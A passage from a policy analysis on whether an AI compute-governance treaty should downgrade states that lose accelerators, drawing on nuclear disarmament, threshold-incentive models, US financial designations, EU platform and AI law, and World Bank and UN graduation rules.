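MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might disappear. A government would then almost have to reinvent the weapons to get them back. They don't claim that this would be impossible. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and gives other countries time to notice. They also give three reasons for caution. People would still know that a bomb is possible, civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work teach some of the same skills, and a crude design might need less skill than the existing programmes used. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, later argued more broadly that lasting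 disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about the weapons.

The argument applies only partly to AI. The Soviet scientists had a description of a bomb and still had to make one. Someone who copies a file of weights has the finished product, and using it takes the more ordinary skill of running a large model on many chips, not the skill of the people who trained it. Their know-how still matters for training the next model.

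Even with only 30,000 working accelerators, State A's teams would be unlikely to lose their skills. The nearest nuclear parallel is the voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958. During the halt, designers relied more on their computer programs, some senior staff left, and one interviewee recalled that young colleagues came to trust their calculations too readily. State A's teams could still run experiments, but fewer and smaller ones. They would probably lose practice with problems that appear only in the largest clusters, such as keeping 100,000 chips working together for months.

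Emigration is a more serious threat, because engineers can leave in months while chips take years to wear out. In the model Tadepalli uses, losing half the researchers as well as 70% of the compute would slow progress to 40% of its old rate. State A would then need about 2.8 years to regain its effective compute through its own research. The best people may also leave first, which is not included in the model.

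AI models that do research themselves could make up for some of this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half once the company's growing research compute is counted. Outsiders will have trouble judging which estimate is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller sign of the same trend at OpenAI, where contributors to the company's coding tool completed very demanding tasks on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

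To the extent that models can do research, some of the know-how is in the weights, and State A keeps it even if its best engineers move abroad. Nuclear weapons are different, because their designers took their judgement with them when they retired. But models doing research need chips to run on, and so do the experiments they propose. By Tadepalli's equation, State A would need about 2.7 times its former research labour to make up for losing 70% of its research compute. It would have to use some of the 30,000 chips to run the models supplying that labour, leaving fewer for experiments.

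### How fast State A could rebuild

Rebuild time is how long a downgraded state would need to regain the capability that first put it in the heavy tier. If that capability is the ability to run a particular model, State A never lost it, so the rebuild time is zero. If it is the old stock of chips, the rebuild time depends on construction and supply.

Finke cites about four months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build. State A needs much less than a gigawatt, because 70,000 H100s draw about 49 megawatts, or perhaps 100 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. At best, it could therefore start construction and have a new large model in around four and a half months, between two annual inspections. This includes the 12 days that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes on 100,000 chips.

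Most states would take longer than the record, because they would have to find the electricity, hire builders and wait for chips. But State A may still have the buildings and power connections from its earlier data centres, in which case it would need only chips. It needs only 20,000 more to cross the 50,000 line again. If the owners had just switched the old chips off, State A could have them running again in weeks.

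None of these times apply while an embargo holds, since a new building is useless without accelerators. State A's rebuild time would then depend either on its chip suppliers or on better methods, which would take about a year to make up for the lost hardware. It seems safer for a treaty to assume the shorter time, because other governments can lift an embargo much faster than inspectors can negotiate their way back into a country.

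### How quickly old weights lose their value

What remains probably matters less than it seems to. AI advances so quickly that a two-year-old model is a poor substitute for a new one, and anyone can download a model better than the old one for free.

Raschka measured how far the best downloadable (open-weight) models trail the best publicly available proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers can't practise on. The private figure may better reflect the gap on real work.

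Suppose State A had a secret model that matched the best public one when its imports stopped. A comparable open model should appear within three to ten months, but under an embargo State A would take years to fall below the tier line. By then, strict security rules for those secret weights would protect almost nothing, because stealing them would give a thief very little that wasn't already on the internet.

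This doesn't hold for every model. A state may have trained one on classified data or for weapons work, and general benchmarks wouldn't measure what it can do. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a secret model could be further ahead than any public comparison shows. And if State A loses most of its compute overnight, for example because a foreign provider cuts off its access to rented chips, its weights will still be up to date.

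Open models also weaken the case for a downgrade because State A can download each new one and run it on the 30,000 chips. The best AI available to it then improves every few months, even if it never trains anything again. This makes its old weights less worth guarding and its remaining chips more useful.

A strict treaty might also help old weights keep their value for longer. The argument that they lose it assumes that other developers keep training better models. If the parties banned training above 10²⁴ operations, as Scher and colleagues propose, models that existed before the ban could stay among the best in the world for years. State A's old weights would then be worth much more than they are in today's race.

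Scale still matters a lot in that race. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. In the 1.1 years State A took to recover its old effective compute, a leading developer following that trend would increase its own nearly twentyfold, with about six times as much hardware and three times the efficiency. State A would regain its earlier capacity but be much further behind the leader than before.

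Serving a whole economy also takes computing capacity, not just a copy of the weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Half a million simultaneous conversations would be plenty for State A's army or its intelligence service, but perhaps not for everyone in the country who wants an assistant.

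### Dangers that depend on absolute capability, and dangers that depend on rank

Whether a downgrade makes sense depends on which of these facts matters for the danger in question. Some dangers begin once a model is good enough, even if other countries' models have become much better. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can do so just as well after its owner has fallen to tenth place. One copy may be enough, so losing 70,000 chips makes almost no difference, and losing another 29,000 wouldn't either.

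Cyberattacks belong partly in this group. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open model GLM 5.3 was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with a few servers could do this, including a state that has lost most of its compute. But the attacks only work until users get the update. Defenders with better models may also find and fix flaws sooner, so a state whose AI is falling behind would probably do worse against well-defended targets but remain dangerous to anyone who updates late.

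The danger of a developer losing control of a very capable system also depends mostly on absolute capability. If there is some level at which a system becomes too dangerous to build, State A may still reach it, though later than the leaders, because its effective compute keeps growing. A heavy tier meant to prevent this would need to track effective compute, because a limit set as a fixed number of chips would become more lenient each year.

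Mass surveillance and large-scale propaganda depend on how much text, speech and video a state can process. State A's capacity for these falls roughly in line with its supply of chips, then recovers as models need less compute to run. This capacity depends little on what other countries have.

Rank matters most for military advantage, economic leverage and the race to build the most powerful system first. A state that could threaten its rivals because its AI was six months ahead can't do so once it is a year behind, even if its models have improved. The dangers that depend on rank shrink when a state loses compute and others keep building. State A's share of the world's compute is a better guide to these dangers than its chip count.

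## How would each rule change what states do?

A downgrade rule also affects states that have never been in the heavy tier. A government about to buy its 50,000th accelerator knows that the purchase will trigger the heavy tier's duties. It will also want to know when those duties would end if it later lost the chips. Under a ratchet, it would keep the duties permanently, even without the chips.

A small model helps estimate how much this matters. Suppose crossing the line brings a state a benefit *b* each year while the compute lasts, and the heavy tier's duties cost it *h* each year. Each year, the state has a chance *q* of losing the compute. It discounts the future at a rate *r*, so at 5% a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today.

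If the treaty downgrades the state as soon as the compute is gone, the benefit and the cost stop together. The state gains *b − h* for each year it spends above the line, so crossing pays if

*b > h*

Under a ratchet, the benefit stops and the cost goes on. A yearly benefit with a chance *q* of ending each year is worth *b ÷ (r + q)* today, while a cost that never ends is worth *h ÷ r*. Crossing pays only if *b ÷ (r + q)* is larger than *h ÷ r*, which rearranges to

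*b > h(1 + q/r)*

With a discount rate of 5% and a 10% chance of loss, the benefit must exceed three times the duty cost. (This 10% is the yearly chance of losing the compute altogether, not the share of chips that wear out.)

An asymmetric rule falls between the one-way and reversible rules. If the duties last another *D* years after the loss, a state gains from crossing when *b > h[1 + (q/r)(1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴰ)]*. The table gives the benefit a state would need, as a multiple of the yearly duty cost.

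| Rule | *q* = 10%, *r* = 5% | *q* = 1%, *r* = 5% | *q* = 10%, *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties end at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duties end after 3 years | 1.27 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Duties end after 20 years | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Ratchet | 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A three-year wait discourages states from crossing a tier threshold far less than a ratchet does. The ratchet matters a lot only to a patient government with an insecure supply of chips. The choice of rule would make little difference to a country that makes its own accelerators and might have a 1% chance of losing them. It would also make little difference to a government that discounts the future at 20% because it doesn't expect to be in office when the consequences arrive.

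The model's estimate of the ratchet's cost is probably too high, because some duties shrink along with the chip stock. If State A's duties cost only a fifth as much after the fall, the multiple drops from 3 to 1.4. The model also holds *q* fixed, although rivals can raise it by imposing export controls.

### Staying below the line, or appearing to

Most states can stop at 49,999 accelerators rather than have none, so the benefit of crossing the threshold comes only from the chips above that number. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each extra accelerator is worth $10,000 a year to a state and the duties cost $100 million a year. If the duties end when a state no longer has the compute, it will cross if it wants more than about 60,000 accelerators. That number rises to about 62,700 under a rule with a three-year wait and about 80,000 under a ratchet.

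A state that wants 70,000 accelerators enters the heavy tier under a reversible rule but stays out under a ratchet. State A, which wants 100,000, enters under either rule. The ratchet leaves the first state with fewer accelerators, but it also keeps inspectors out of a country that could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days.

Hiding chips is also more profitable under a ratchet. A state that hides the fact that it has crossed the threshold saves $100 million a year. Those savings are worth about $670 million today if the duties would have ended when the state no longer had the compute (100 ÷ 0.15), and $2 billion if the duties would have been permanent (100 ÷ 0.05). Hidden chips are already hard to find, so a treaty shouldn't roughly triple the incentive to hide them.

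A state that expects to grow could refuse to join. Refusing is less attractive when membership brings large benefits, as it does in Scher and colleagues' draft, which restricts chip sales to outsiders. A state close to the threshold might also ask for more time, as Bangladesh did over its graduation from the UN's list of least developed countries.

The option to withdraw limits how much a ratchet can cost a state. After State A has lost its chips, it will stay only if membership is worth more to it than the duties cost. If membership is worth $40 million a year and the duties still cost $100 million, State A will leave and lose only the $40 million a year. The multiple is then 1.8 rather than 3. The other parties would also lose their right to inspect a country that still has its model weights, 30,000 chips and the engineers to use them.

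### What can be said for a ratchet

The parties to some treaties would want to discourage states from crossing the line, so that as few countries as possible have very large stocks of compute. A rule that makes holding 70,000 accelerators unattractive would serve that aim. A ratchet does this without making inspections any heavier for states already above the line, since it adds nothing to their duties while their chips last. Tripling the duties could have a similar effect, but every state in the heavy tier would then face the extra burden.

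A ratchet discourages the wrong states. In the model, it triples the bar for a country that depends on imported chips but raises it by only a fifth for one with a secure supply. There is no obvious reason to think the country with the insecure supply is more dangerous. The ratchet also discourages a state only once. If State A falls to 30,000 accelerators and keeps all its duties, it can go back above 50,000 without taking on any new ones. If it had been downgraded, it would have to accept the duties again, which would give it a reason to hesitate before rebuilding.

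The other argument for a ratchet is that it saves work later. Because State A can never move down a tier, nobody has to measure its decline, vote on it, or resist its allies' lobbying, and no rival can block the move to win a concession on something else. This seems a stronger argument than deterrence, particularly for a new inspectorate with few staff. But a state will fight harder to avoid a permanent decision, so disputes over whether it crossed the threshold at all would offset some of the work saved.

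### What firms and governments do near a threshold

There is good evidence that firms respond to a line of this kind. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what those laws cost. They started from a standard model in which better managers run larger firms, so without the laws the number of firms should decline smoothly as size increases. An excess of firms just under 50 employees and a shortage just above it then indicate how much firms will give up to avoid the rules.

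Garicano and colleagues find that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, which isn't large but was enough to keep some firms from growing. In an earlier version of the paper, based on data from 2002 to 2007, they estimate the loss at under 1% of GDP if wages adjust freely and over 5% if they can't fall. Workers lost the most and small firms gained.

States would probably bunch below the threshold as well, though we can't estimate how much from the French figures. France has many firms near 50 employees, while an AI treaty might have only a few states near 50,000 accelerators, each making a political decision. If the treaty counts only the accelerators on a state's own territory, the state can also stop at 49,999 and rent the rest abroad, an option that works better for chips than for staff.

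The evidence that governments falsify their figures is weaker. The World Bank uses income per person to help decide which countries get its cheapest finance, so a government that depends on aid has a reason to look poor. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for under-reported national income. They found no sign of it in the currently published figures and conclude that later revisions have largely, perhaps entirely, removed any bias in the early releases.

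This is more reassuring for researchers than for a treaty body, which has to make decisions using the early figures. A state that under-reports its chips may avoid the heavy tier this year, even if statisticians correct the number later. The result also doesn't show that governments cheated in the first releases. Income is harder to fake than a chip count in one respect, because statisticians can compare it with many other data series. A treaty could reduce the benefit of early cheating by applying the duties, or a penalty, from the date the state actually crossed the threshold.

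### Real reductions and sham ones

A reversible rule gives a state already in the heavy tier a reason to own fewer accelerators. A country with 55,000 accelerators could sell 5,001 of them, lose $50 million a year in benefits and save $100 million in duties. Under a ratchet, selling would save it nothing in duties, so it would keep the accelerators.

But State A, with 100,000 accelerators, would have to give up $500 million a year to save the same $100 million. With these invented figures, only states with fewer than about 60,000 accelerators, which need the reward least, would deliberately reduce their stocks.

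A lower exit line further weakens the incentive to reduce. Suppose the treaty releases states only when they fall below 40,000 accelerators, so that they don't move in and out of the tier with every delivery of chips. The country with 55,000 accelerators would now have to give up $150 million a year to save $100 million, so it would not reduce. In this example, no state above the 50,000 line would have a reason to. Drafters may still want the lower exit line for stability, but they should expect to lose some voluntary reductions.

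A state can also appear smaller by temporarily switching off chips it still owns. If inspectors count working chips on one known date each year, State A could switch off 50,001 accelerators for two weeks, which would cost it about $19 million and save $100 million. If the treaty instead requires a full year below the line, State A would have to leave half of its chips idle for that year, at a cost of $500 million, and would return to the heavy tier when it switched them on again. A long enough waiting period makes idling chips about as expensive as losing them, provided inspectors can tell whether the chips are running.

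A one-year wait has no effect on chips that have moved abroad, because the state's developers can keep using them during that year. Transporting the chips and putting up a new building might be expensive, but the state would pay for this only once. To stop states from doing this, the treaty has to count the chips that a state's companies own or use, wherever they are.

### GE Capital's way out

US financial law has both a way for companies to leave a stricter tier and something close to a one-way rule. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs, can designate a nonbank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's collapse could threaten the whole financial system. The Council must review each designation at least once a year and end it if two-thirds of its members, including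 the chair, find that the company no longer meets the standard.

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, entered this heavy tier in July 2013 and left it in June 2016. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) reports that the company had disposed of about $272 billion of assets since 2012 and more than halved in size. Its short-term funding had fallen from $98 billion to $14 billion. It had once been the largest US issuer of commercial paper, a kind of short-term company debt, but its outstanding paper had fallen from $43 billion to $5 billion. It had also sold its US banks and stopped lending to US consumers.

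Besides size, the Council considered three ways GE Capital's failure could spread: losses for its lenders, a forced sale of its assets that would push down prices, and the loss of services that customers couldn't easily get elsewhere. It found that all three dangers had shrunk greatly, although GE Capital was still complex and a leader in aircraft leasing. An AI treaty that worked this way would require an assessment of what State A could still do with 30,000 chips and its old weights. The chip count would be one piece of evidence.

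The Council released GE Capital fairly quickly, voting 89 days after the company sent its written request on 31 March 2016. The vote was unanimous, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016). *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* quotes the Treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, calling designation "a two-way process".

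It's less clear that GE Capital shrank because of the prospect of release. The company's four stated reasons for selling were commercial: the market for lenders of its type had changed, other owners would value the assets more, prices were good, and GE wanted a finance arm closer to its industrial work. But GE Capital began meeting the staff of Council members in early 2015, before it announced the main sales that April, and told them what it planned and how this could reduce the risk. The prospect of release probably helped, but we can't tell by how much from one company.

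Part of the reduction was also a transfer, because General Electric took over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's debt and lenders came to depend on the parent company instead. FSOC counted this in the company's favour but noted that it would help less if both companies got into trouble at once. An inspectorate would face a similar problem if State A transferred its accelerators to an ally. State A would own fewer accelerators, but whether the danger was smaller would depend on what the ally let State A do with them.

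### Section 117 and the release of Zions

Some US banks had a much harder exit. Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act covers any bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) that had at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and took part in the government's bailout programme. If such a company later stops being a bank holding company, it goes straight into the tier that GE Capital was in. Lawyers call this the "Hotel California" provision, as in A&O Shearman's *US FSOC announces proposed decision to not apply Hotel California provision*.

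The section applies to a company based on what it was in 2010, regardless of what has changed since. It isn't entirely one-way, because the company can appeal to the Council, which can grant the appeal by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. If the Council refuses, it must review its decision at least once a year, according to the text in FindLaw's *Treatment of certain companies that cease to be bank holding companies*.

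Congress wrote the section to stop sham exits. FSOC's *Final Decision of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) cites a Senate report explaining that a risky company should stay under supervision even if it sells or closes its bank. The section also covers successors, and the Council read this to include companies that had never been bank holding companies, because otherwise any company could escape by merging into such a company. A treaty could treat exported chips similarly, by making the duties follow the hardware or its users.

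Zions, a bank based in Utah, tested the appeal process in 2018. It wanted to merge its holding company into its main bank, which already held 99.7% of the group's assets, so the business would hardly change. Zions had grown from $51 billion of assets in 2010, just over the threshold, to $66 billion at the end of 2017. It had also repaid its $1.4 billion of bailout money in 2012.

The Council removed Zions' systemic risk label in September 2018, less than five months after the bank applied. Zions ranked last among 40 large institutions in importance to the financial system. It was the first bank to lose the label at the Council's discretion, according to American Banker's *FSOC removes Zions' systemic risk label*. The appeal corrected a mistake caused by a simple size threshold, but the first successful appeal came eight years after the law passed.

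Being just above the line was expensive in the meantime. The ABA Banking Journal (2018) reports that Zions' chief executive, Harris Simmons, told Congress in 2015 that the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on software, technology and outside services as a result. Zions also had to hire nearly 500 full-time compliance, risk and audit staff. These costs came from the $50 billion threshold in general, not from section 117, which would have kept Zions in a heavy tier after the merger.

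In 2018 Congress also raised that general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. This eased the rules for a whole class of banks, including many that had grown, while section 117 still required Zions to appeal. This suggests that a strict rule doesn't end bargaining. Companies that can't get out individually can still ask the legislature to change the threshold, and states in a treaty could ask for an amendment.

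The comparison is limited because states can leave a treaty, whereas a bank can't withdraw from American law and keep operating in America. A ratchet that worked on banks might therefore drive out the states it was meant to bind.

### One year below the line in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much more mechanical rule for removing obligations. It puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They have to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for an independent audit every year. Under the adopted text from the Council of the EU, the European Commission must end a platform's designation if it stays below the user threshold for an uninterrupted year, without a vote or any proof that the platform has become less dangerous. The duties stop four months after the Commission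 notifies the platform.

Only one service, the pornography site Stripchat, has left this way. As of November 2026, the European Commission's list of designated services has 29 entries and one termination. The Commission designated Stripchat in December 2023 and released it on 27 May 2025. *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* (European Commission, 2025) reports that Stripchat had asked for its release and that the Commission checked its user numbers before agreeing.

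On the same day, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat for suspected failures to protect children while the platform was in the heavy tier. The Commission issued preliminary findings in March 2026, about six months after the heavier duties ended. Stripchat also kept the general duties that apply to smaller platforms, including protecting minors, supervised by a regulator in Cyprus. An AI treaty could work the same way. If State A hid training runs while it was above the line, it could still face consequences after a downgrade.

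Brandstätter (2025), in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*, reports that Stripchat's operator kept asking judges to cancel the original designation even after the platform's release, arguing that new data showed it had never had enough users. The case was still pending in February 2026, according to EU Law Analysis (2026). If the operator is right, Stripchat spent about 17 months under the heavier duties because its users were miscounted.

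Meta won a similar case in June 2026 under a related law, the Digital Markets Act, which puts duties on "gatekeepers" that control how businesses reach customers online. The Commission had already removed Facebook Marketplace's gatekeeper status a year earlier. The court annulled the original 2023 designation as well, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026). It did so partly because the count of business users had become inadequate after the platform changed in 2023, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*.

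Both companies kept contesting their placement in the tier after they had been released from it. The possibility of release evidently doesn't end every dispute over placement, and companies would presumably have fought at least as hard if the duties had been permanent.

The Digital Services Act does better at discouraging under-reporting. Platforms publish their own user numbers at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA*, but the Commission can designate a platform using any information it has, even if the platform doesn't report. The online marketplace Temu started operating in the EU in April 2023, and the Commission designated it 13 months later using the information then available. By October 2024, Temu was reporting about 93.7 million users, more than twice the threshold, according to the European Commission's *The application of Article 33 of Regulation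 (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). A treaty body could have a similar power to place a state in the heavy tier using trade records or satellite images.

The choice of what to count matters here, as it does for chips. Zalando, a fashion retailer, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but 26.8 million for third-party content. A court confirmed its designation in September 2025, although the smaller figure would put it well below the threshold.

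A treaty shouldn't copy the Act's four-month delay in both directions. For AI, it would be safer to delay lifting the obligations when a state drops below the line, but to reimpose them as soon as it crosses back above. The Act gives a newly designated platform four months before its duties begin, which is reasonable for a company that has to hire auditors. With the same delay, State A could rebuild, cross the line and complete several 12-day training runs before its obligations applied.

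### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places general-purpose AI models that present "systemic risk" in a heavy tier with a narrow exit. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 2026, distinguishes between two groups of models.

If the Commission has designated a model at its own discretion, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider can't get a reassessment merely by repeating that the original decision was wrong, which is the argument Stripchat is making in court.

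The article doesn't provide for later reassessment of a model that enters the tier because it exceeds the Act's compute threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue then that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

This is close to a ratchet for models, and it is easier to defend than a ratchet for states. The number of operations used to train a model can't fall afterwards, so the model never drops back below the threshold. Its danger relative to newer models can change, though, and the provider of a five-year-old model might reasonably want to cite that. State A's chip stock can fall, which gives it a better claim to a reassessment than a model's provider has. If the treaty copied the discretionary procedure, State A could apply for a reassessment six months after graduating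 and every six months after that, citing the loss of 70,000 chips as its new reason. The treaty body could still refuse to reopen the question, so State A would not be guaranteed a downgrade.

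## How do aid regimes treat countries that fall back?

The regimes that states have made for themselves are a closer guide to a treaty than the rules for banks and online platforms. The aid system has decades of experience with countries that fall back. A country that graduates loses cheap loans, grants and easier access to markets, and it gets them back if it is downgraded after a crisis.

### The World Bank's 13 returns

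The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that lends to poor countries at little or no interest and sometimes gives them grants. Richer developing countries borrow from another part of the Bank on less favorable terms. A country normally qualifies for IDA if its income per person is below a cut-off ($1,315 in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024) and it is not creditworthy, meaning that it could not keep up payments on new foreign debt at market rates over the long term.

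Leaving IDA takes years. A country that stays above the cut-off for more than two years moves into a "gap" group and pays somewhat more for its loans. Once the Bank finds it creditworthy, it joins a "blend" group that can borrow from both parts of the Bank. Past graduates typically spent about two of IDA's three-year funding rounds in the blend group before they left.

The World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023) reports that 46 countries had graduated from IDA by late 2023 and that 13 of them (28%) had returned. The Bank calls this reverse graduation.

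| Country | Fiscal year of return | Main cause | Income per person (cut-off) | Status in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1989 | Lower oil prices | $370 ($580) | In IDA |
| Egypt | 1991 | Gulf crisis, domestic policies, lower oil prices | $630 ($700) | Left again in 1999 |
| Honduras | 1991 | Currency devaluation | $483 ($700) | In IDA |
| Nicaragua | 1991 | Internal and external imbalances | No figure ($700) | In IDA |
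| Philippines | 1991 | Currency devaluation, Gulf crisis | $645 ($700) | Left again in 1993 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1992 | Recession | $730 ($740) | In IDA |
| Zimbabwe | 1992 | Economic mismanagement | $650 ($740) | In IDA, inactive |
| Cameroon | 1994 | Recession, currency devaluation | $780 ($835) | In IDA |
| Republic of Congo | 1994 | Recession, lower oil prices | $805 ($835) | In IDA |
| Indonesia | 1999 | Asian financial crisis | $770 ($925) | Left again in 2008 |
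| Papua New Guinea | 2003 | Trade shock, drought | $760 ($885) | In IDA |
| Syria | 2017 | Civil war | $1,153 ($1,185) | In IDA, inactive |
| Sri Lanka | 2023 | Economic collapse, default | $3,820 ($1,255) | In IDA |

Nine of the 13 came back between fiscal 1989 and 1994. (The Bank puts the share at over 70%, but nine of 13 is 69%.) Falling oil prices, the Gulf crisis and currency devaluations each hit more than one of them. Only four more came back in the next 29 years. Requests for a downgrade under an AI treaty could bunch in the same way. A market collapse might lead several states to apply at once, when the inspectorate would have the least time to check each one.

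The returns also tended to last. The Philippines left again after two years, Egypt after eight and Indonesia after nine. The other ten were still in IDA in fiscal 2024, seven of them at least 30 years after coming back.

Few of these falls look like attempts to game the rules. Of the 12 countries that returned before Sri Lanka, nine restructured their foreign debts, which governments don't do lightly, and Syria and Zimbabwe had long-standing arrears.

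The Bank can also move a country only partway back. Seven of the 13 returned only to the blend group, and an AI treaty could have a similar middle tier. In a short crisis, the Bank can also lend on IDA terms for a limited period without changing a country's status. It did this for Moldova and Mongolia, which had graduated in mid-2020 as the pandemic unfolded. State A could similarly get a year or two of relief from its share of the inspectorate's costs while staying in the heavy tier.

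### Indonesia and Sri Lanka

Indonesia first graduated from IDA in fiscal 1980. The Asian financial crisis then pushed its income per person down to $770, below the cut-off of $925, and the World Bank judged that it could no longer borrow everything it needed on ordinary terms. Indonesia therefore met both of IDA's tests and rejoined through the blend group. It graduated again in fiscal 2008.

Sri Lanka met only one of the conditions for returning to IDA. It had graduated from IDA in fiscal 2017, and its growth was already slowing in 2019 when the pandemic cut its earnings from tourism and remittances. It ran short of foreign currency for essential imports and defaulted on its bonds. IDA's participants, mainly donor governments, endorsed its return on 2 November 2022, and the change took effect on 5 December. But Sri Lanka's income per person was $3,820, about three times the cut-off. In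 every earlier case for which a figure is available, income was below the cut-off.

The Bank got around this by measuring poverty differently. It noted that other countries were now graduating at incomes far above the cut-off, and it expected Sri Lanka's income to fall below the level at which the country had graduated. Graduates usually have to repay their old IDA loans faster, often by doubling their payments of principal, but the Bank cancelled this requirement for Sri Lanka when the country returned to IDA.

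When the income and creditworthiness tests disagreed, the Bank followed creditworthiness, which more directly measures whether a country can pay its own way. Income is mostly a sign of that ability, which Sri Lanka clearly lacked. The same reasoning could count against State A, which has fallen below the chip threshold. If State A still has the capability that the threshold was meant to capture, a treaty body that reasoned as the Bank did would refuse the downgrade.

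### The Bank's proposed framework

After Sri Lanka's return to IDA, the association's participants asked the World Bank for written criteria. In November 2023 the Bank's management proposed a framework for deep and lasting crises. Creditworthiness would still come first, and Bank staff would assess it under eight headings, including political risk, public debt and the health of the financial sector.

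The income test would use a new threshold, the average income of gap and blend countries excluding very small states. In fiscal 2024 this was $2,226. Staff would also look at trends in poverty, exposure to shocks, the quality of public institutions and the government's commitment to reform. Meeting the tests would start a full review of the country's situation but would not guarantee readmission.

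Sri Lanka's $3,820 was far above $2,226 too, so the proposed line wouldn't have covered the case that prompted it. The Bank could still have readmitted Sri Lanka, because the framework treats the average as a guide. This seems reasonable for unusual cases, but it leaves a country in trouble unsure whether it will be readmitted. The framework was also a proposal for donors to discuss, so it is better evidence of how the Bank's management thinks about returns than of IDA's current rules.

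Management wanted a new cut-off because the old one had lost much of its meaning. The Bank adjusts the cut-off for inflation but not for growth in the world economy, and it fell from 17.4% of average world income per person in fiscal 1989 to 10.3% in fiscal 2024. A fixed cut-off for chips would lose relative value much faster. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, a cut-off of 50,000 accelerators would fall by the same proportion, relative to the world total, in under seven months.

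### The UN list of least developed countries

The UN's list of least developed countries had 45 members in 2024. Members receive trade preferences, aid commitments and help taking part in international negotiations. The Committee for Development Policy, a group of 24 experts, reviews the list every three years. It sends its recommendations to the UN's Economic and Social Council for endorsement, and the General Assembly makes the final decision.

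The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) sets out different rules for joining and leaving the category. The committee uses three criteria: income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks.

| | Joining the list | Leaving the list |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria to meet | All three | Usually two of the three |
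| Thresholds | Set at each review | Set at each review, at a higher level |
| Number of reviews | One | Two in a row |
| When it takes effect | Immediately | After at least three years of preparation |
| Country's consent | Needed | Not needed |

As an exception, a country can leave on income alone if its income is more than three times the usual exit threshold. A country between the entry and exit thresholds keeps whatever status it has. The committee says the entry and exit rules differ so that short-term fluctuations don't move countries in and out of the category.

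No country that left the UN's list had rejoined it by April 2024, and the next regular review isn't until 2027. Only eight countries had left by 2025, half of them since 2017. If each had the same 28% risk of falling back as IDA's graduates, there would still be about a 7% chance that none returned. Most have also had much less time to fall back, so the lack of returns is weak evidence that the UN's graduates are more secure.

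The entry rules probably explain part of it. A graduate whose income collapsed would also need a poor score on health and education and another on vulnerability before it could rejoin. It might therefore fall below the standard for leaving the list and still be far from qualifying to rejoin.

The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025) proposes letting a country apply for readmission within nine years of leaving the category if it no longer meets the exit criteria. The committee would have to find that the setback was more than temporary, and the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly would then have to agree. During those nine years, a moderate test would replace the current, very demanding one.

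Even experts find it hard to tell a temporary fall from a lasting one. The committee declined to recommend Cameroon for the list in 1997, and the Republic of Congo in 2000 and 2006, because it thought their problems were transitory. Both countries had returned to IDA in fiscal 1994 and were still there 30 years later. The UN committee assesses structural handicaps, while the Bank looks largely at debt. Still, if a treaty required a judgment on whether a state's loss of compute was permanent, some of those judgments would probably be wrong too.

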